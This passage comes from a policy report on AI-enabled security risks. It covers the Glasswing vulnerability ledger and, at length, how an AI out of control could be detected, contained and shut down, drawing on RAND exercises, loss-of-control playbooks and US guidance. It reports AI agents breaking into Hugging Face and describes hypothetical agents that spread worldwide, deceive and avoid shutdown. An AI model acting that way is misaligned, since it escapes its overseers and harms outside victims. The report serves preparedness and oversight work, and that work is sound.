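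Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give security researchers and software companies access to its strongest models for this purpose. It publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. The security company VulnCheck compared two versions of the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

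| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, after excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, counted 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. Another 217 had been fixed, a repair rate of about 4 percent.

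The true fix rate is probably higher. VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that when partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair their own products, those fixes never appear in the ledger. Some reports also don't need a fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic weren't vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six, all of low severity.

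False alarms from vulnerability scans create work, because somebody has to check them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic's new service lets maintainers request a scan and shifts the work of checking the results from Anthropic to them.

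AI can't yet reliably fix the backlog of software vulnerabilities by itself. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading models on repairing six serious and complex flaws under various conditions. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or changed how the program behaved, and they rarely produced a complete repair. The paper recommends keeping skilled engineers in charge, but such engineers are in short supply.

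So far attackers seem to have made little use of these discoveries. Of the 442 published vulnerabilities, VulnCheck knew of only two that anyone had exploited. But published flaws often have a fix already, so this is weak evidence about the thousands still waiting for one. The backlog does show that defenders can still be slower than attackers when both have the same AI.

### Measuring each barrier

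Researchers could settle much of the biological question by repeating Active Site's trial with current models and three groups: people without AI, people with ordinary AI and people with AI whose safeguards have been removed. The safeguards would be working if the last group did much better than the other two, and failing if both AI groups did equally well and beat the group without AI. The trial would have to be much larger than the original, with more than 400 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in success from 5 to 10 percent.

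Parry and colleagues asked respondents in advance how the result would change their forecasts. The median forecast for the annual chance of a large outbreak would rise to 0.7 percent if a quarter of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it, and to 1.3 percent if half succeeded with AI.

Governments could check suppliers by placing harmless test orders that ought to raise an alarm and counting how many companies fill them. For open-weight models, an independent team could try to restore the abilities the developer removed, then publish how much time and computing power that took. A safeguard would stop most determined groups if undoing it cost millions of dollars, but none if it cost a few hundred.

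For software, the most important measure is how many serious flaws remain unpatched on machines in use when attackers first exploit them. Anthropic's ledger doesn't show this, since a maintainer may release a fix months before a hospital installs it. Software makers and operators would have to report when fixes are released and when they are installed. If the delay between the two shrank even as AI found more flaws, Buterin's optimism about computer security would look justified. If it kept growing, better bug-finding models would mostly add to the list of flaws that defenders have yet to patch.

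## Whether an AI running out of control or without permission could be stopped

To stop an AI that is out of control or running without permission, people have to find every copy and turn it off. How hard this is depends mostly on where the copies are. A developer can cut the power to its own computers. If a copy is on rented machines, the developer needs the cloud company's help, and if copies have spread to thousands of computers in many countries, no single organisation can reach them all. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that even inside one company there is no single off switch, because a powerful AI system runs across many computers.

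An emergency response needs several organisations. They have to notice the problem, confirm what it is, take charge, contain the AI, restore normal services and report what happened. They have to finish the first four stages, up to containing the AI, before the harm becomes irreversible.

### Who would do each job

The table covers the United States, where most of the leading companies are.

| Stage | Who does it now | What is missing |
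|---|---|---|
| Notice | The AI company, or the victim of an attack | A public body that watches for trouble inside the companies |
| Confirm | Company investigators, security firms and intelligence agencies | An agreed point at which an incident becomes an emergency |
| Take charge | Company managers, and possibly several federal bodies | One agency with clear responsibility for AI emergencies |
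| Contain | AI companies, cloud companies and network operators, each on its own machines | A tested way to coordinate a shutdown across many companies, especially abroad |
| Restore | Each company and each victim | An outsider who has to approve the restart |
| Report | The company, to a state or the EU if the incident is serious enough | A general federal duty to report |

In October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published joint guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It lists ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. One is to check containment before letting the agents run again. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. All ten are voluntary, so a company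 could adopt the technical practices but skip the last three because they might embarrass it.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Victims are often the only people who can shut an intruder out of their own systems, and Hugging Face had to shut out AI agents without knowing whose they were.

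It is also unclear who would take charge. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, already works with the operators of power, water and other essential services. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA has been left out of public discussion of the task force, and that experts think the task force could stumble without it. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. That would help most when someone attacks an AI company, but it is less clear how much it would help if the attacker were the company's own model.

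The United States has had a general plan for serious cyberattacks since 2016. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, reports that a 2024 draft update includes a scale from white, for an insignificant incident, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives. An AI attacking power stations would score high, but a model that had only copied itself onto rented computers might score near the bottom, even though it would be easiest to stop at that stage.

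*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The listing gives Chinese officials a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that they could shut down an escaped model.

### Four rehearsals at RAND

In 2025 RAND rehearsed an AI emergency four times, with players in the roles of the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water systems and power supplies kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, investigators find that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun to take over factories.

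The players' choices depended above all on who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If AI agents had acted alone, the players would want China's help to lock down networks. They didn't think they could do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure.

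The players also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, and concluded that the government would be bad at this. Officials would have to know which machines were in use and reach the companies that made them, including foreign companies. The off switches would also have to work on machines the AI had already taken over. The players said the United States had neither a detailed plan for this nor the means to carry one out.

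Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They talked for two hours without actually shutting anything down, so the exercises are better evidence of missing plans than of how quickly a real response would go. They also started late in the scenario, because the agents had spread worldwide before anyone knew AI was responsible.

### Four plans for losing control

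Planning for AI emergencies is a young field. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed borrowing from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where people prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. Four more detailed plans followed between July 2025 and May 2026:

- Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, wrote RAND's plan, which covers detection, escalation and containment.
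- Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, which is mainly about limiting what AI systems can reach.
- The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, adapts a warning method from intelligence agencies.
- *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, from May 2026, begins with an AI that is already out of control.

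| Plan | Core proposal | What it assumes about the AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Shared warning signs, escalation rules, and possibly compulsory reporting | People may fail to contain it if it gains too many resources before they notice | Which containment methods would work |
| Stix and colleagues | Limits on where AI works and what it may do there | It could cause a disaster through misalignment or an ordinary malfunction | How likely a disaster is, and which abilities would lead to one |
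| Institute for Security and Technology | Warning levels based on seven kinds of behaviour | It will probably slip out of control gradually | What anyone has to do at each level |
| *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* | Automatic cut-offs for accidents, and step-by-step escalation against a hostile AI | It needs infrastructure that people can shut down | How to detect and confirm an incident, and how countries would cooperate |

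### When to raise the alarm

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. One reason is that people disagree about what counts as loss of control. A Senate bill that Stix and colleagues quote includes any case where an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions. A government that used this definition as its trigger would be declaring emergencies all the time, while one that waited until it had no clear way to regain control would probably declare its first emergency too late.

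Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose a scale that is useful to planners, with three degrees of loss of control based on how badly an incident affects people and how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation causes some harm but falls below the economic threshold that American agencies use for national-level events. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Emergency services can prepare for this kind. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, like human extinction. The scale leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose their say in what happens, because Stix and colleagues considered it too uncertain to include.

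The Institute for Security and Technology focuses on seven earlier indicators, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and taking resources without permission. At level 1, such behaviour has been seen only in research or controlled tests. At level 3, it appears repeatedly in products that people use, and at level 5, attempts to correct it no longer work.

OpenAI's July incident fits more than one of these levels. The agents were in a test, which suggests level 1, but they harmed an outside company, and measurable harm is a sign of level 4. An official could defend either score, so the levels would give little help in deciding whether to wake the president. They would also be less useful in a fast takeoff, when the world might go from level 2 to level 5 before a committee could agree on the current level.

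Apollo Research's plan depends less on spotting the right moment. It advises people to consider where an AI system will work, what it can reach there and what it has permission to do. For instance, an AI that schedules repairs at a power station may need to read maintenance records but not to control the turbines. People can follow this sensible advice today, but Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to make people grant AI systems increasing access, until a single failure could lead to a loss of control. They call this the "state of vulnerability". Solving alignment wouldn't end it, because an ordinary malfunction could still set off a disaster.

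### Accidents and hostile AI

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends different responses to accidents and to hostile AI. In an accident, many systems might interact too fast for people to follow, as in the 2010 flash crash. For such accidents, the paper proposes a circuit breaker that works immediately and is easy to reset, like the automatic halts on stock exchanges or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. A hostile AI adapts to what people do, so the paper says they should escalate in steps, each requiring more senior approval than the last, and keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

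The paper puts these measures in three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Class 1 could mean shutting down whole cloud regions or parts of the network. In class 2, governments turn off power and production and accept catastrophic harm to their own people to prevent something worse. In every class, engineers also have to remove the AI after containing it. If they restore the network first, they may face the same problem again.

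This plan works only if people know which kind of incident they face, but the paper leaves out detection and verification. RAND's players, for example, couldn't tell a Chinese attack from an AI acting alone. If officials mistook a hostile AI for an accident, they would use a circuit breaker, and the AI could resume when they reset it.

OpenAI avoids some of this difficulty on its own computers by pausing activity without first having to prove that the AI is hostile. Axios reports that when the company's monitoring flags dangerous behaviour, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In November, OpenAI added in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a good rule for a research project, where a false alarm wastes a few hours of work, but a false alarm that blacked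 out a country would kill people.

A rough formula shows how sure leaders should be before they order something that drastic. Let p be the chance that the AI causes a catastrophe if they do nothing, and q the chance that a shutdown would prevent it. Let H be the number of people the catastrophe would kill, and C the number the shutdown would kill. The shutdown saves lives on average if

p × q × H > C

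Suppose, using invented numbers, that the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, and that the shutdown would kill 1 million and has a 20 percent chance of working. Leaders should order the shutdown only if p, the probability of the catastrophe without it, is above 5 percent. If hospitals had backup power and cities had stored food, the shutdown might kill only 100,000 people, and the threshold would fall to 0.5 percent.

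Preparing the population therefore partly makes up for poor information about the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends investing in food, medicine and power supplies because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people can survive it. It also describes such investments as politically easier than slowing AI down.

### Last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a hostile AI that had already spread around the world. None of the three options he studied for RAND looks reliable, and all of them could do serious harm:

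- Nuclear explosions in space might damage the electronics the AI depends on. They would also damage infrastructure that people depend on, and other countries might take them for the start of a nuclear war.
- A global internet shutdown would cut off essential services. It probably wouldn't be complete, because the internet has so many alternative connections.
- Specialised AI tools could hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. They would be less destructive, but they are speculative and might themselves get out of control.

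In the formula, q is low or unknown for all three, and C is enormous for the first two. Vermeer concludes that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis and, above all, prevent one from reaching this point.

People might still be able to stop an AI earlier. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and anything that required lengthy negotiation with other countries. A developer that notices its model misbehaving can probably still shut it down if the model is confined to the developer's own machines. The chances get worse with every additional company and country that has to act, and nobody has shown a dependable way to stop a capable AI that has spread worldwide.

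### Stolen, leaked and undisclosed models

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA uses "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told the AI to take. Some unsanctioned deployments therefore don't count, such as a stolen model under the thief's control. Shutting down such a model is mainly a job for security staff, police and diplomats.

Security before a theft matters most, because nobody can reliably get a stolen model back. Police who seize a hard drive can't be sure that the thief made no other copies. If the thief is a foreign government with its own data centres, as in *AI 2027*, the police can't seize the drive. The victim's government can still warn likely targets, speed up software fixes and try to limit the thief's supply of chips.

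In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Such chips could deny computing power to a stolen copy of an AI in another country. But the technology would have to withstand sophisticated tampering, countries would have to agree to put it in every advanced chip, and it would do little about most chips already in use.

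Governments also need to hear about a theft quickly. California's SB 53 requires companies to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to injury or death, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. Requiring companies to report the theft itself would give officials a chance to act before anyone was hurt.

An employee who copies a model is easier to deal with at first, because the company can cut off the employee's access and the police can get a search warrant, but they have to act before the employee sells the copy or puts it online. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing confidential files about AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, he had uploaded files to a personal account over about a year. If the files had been model weights, a foreign buyer could have been running the model long before the arrest.

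Stricter security against insiders can also silence people who want to report a danger. Somani and colleagues recommend protecting model weights better and giving AI company employees safe channels for disclosure. Companies need both, because a company that treats every worried employee as a possible thief, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, loses some of the people most likely to notice that a model is out of control.

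Police and security guards are little help when a company secretly runs a powerful model for its own purposes. If its managers have approved the use, it is unsanctioned only when the company also needed permission from someone outside. Companies should have to disclose which models they are running and what those models are doing. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the state sees only the summary, and a company could leave a model out of it. Evaluators working inside the company might notice the omission.

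If China stole an American model and then lost control of it, the US government would want to punish China for the theft but would also urgently need its help to find the copies. Players in RAND's game regarded confronting China and cooperating with it as alternatives, so a plan for this case would have to specify which to do first.

### Tests that could settle the question

Many exercises so far have mainly tested procedures and communication. SecurityWeek reports that CISA's first AI incident exercise brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry to look for better ways to share information and respond. This helps people learn whom to call. To find out whether they could stop an AI, they would have to carry out parts of the response for real:

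- **Identifying the cause.** Several teams could receive the same early evidence of an attack. The culprit would be a foreign government in some runs, an AI in others and an ordinary software fault in the rest. If the teams did little better than guessing, governments would have to rely on measures that make sense whatever the cause.
- **Finding every copy.** Organisers could place a harmless program on the computers of several cloud companies in different countries, then ask the companies and governments to remove it as if it were an escaped model. An outside team that knew where all the copies were would count the ones left after a day, a week and a month.
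- **Living through a shutdown.** A city could run its hospitals and water supply for a day without the internet or outside AI services, with backups ready. The failures would show how much harm a real shutdown might do and which repairs would reduce it most.

Institutions would learn more from failing to remove a harmless program from a few data centres than from succeeding. If they failed, they couldn't be expected to remove an AI that was trying to stay. But even if they removed every copy of the program, a far more capable AI might still defeat them.

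A real escape would be stronger evidence of whether containment works. If a model copied itself onto computers in several countries, the developer and the cloud companies might find and stop every copy within hours. If outside investigators then confirmed months later that none had reappeared, there would be much more reason to expect containment to work against models of that ability. Confidence should fall sharply if the search took weeks because nobody knew who could order a shutdown, or if another copy turned up after the company had announced that the incident was over.
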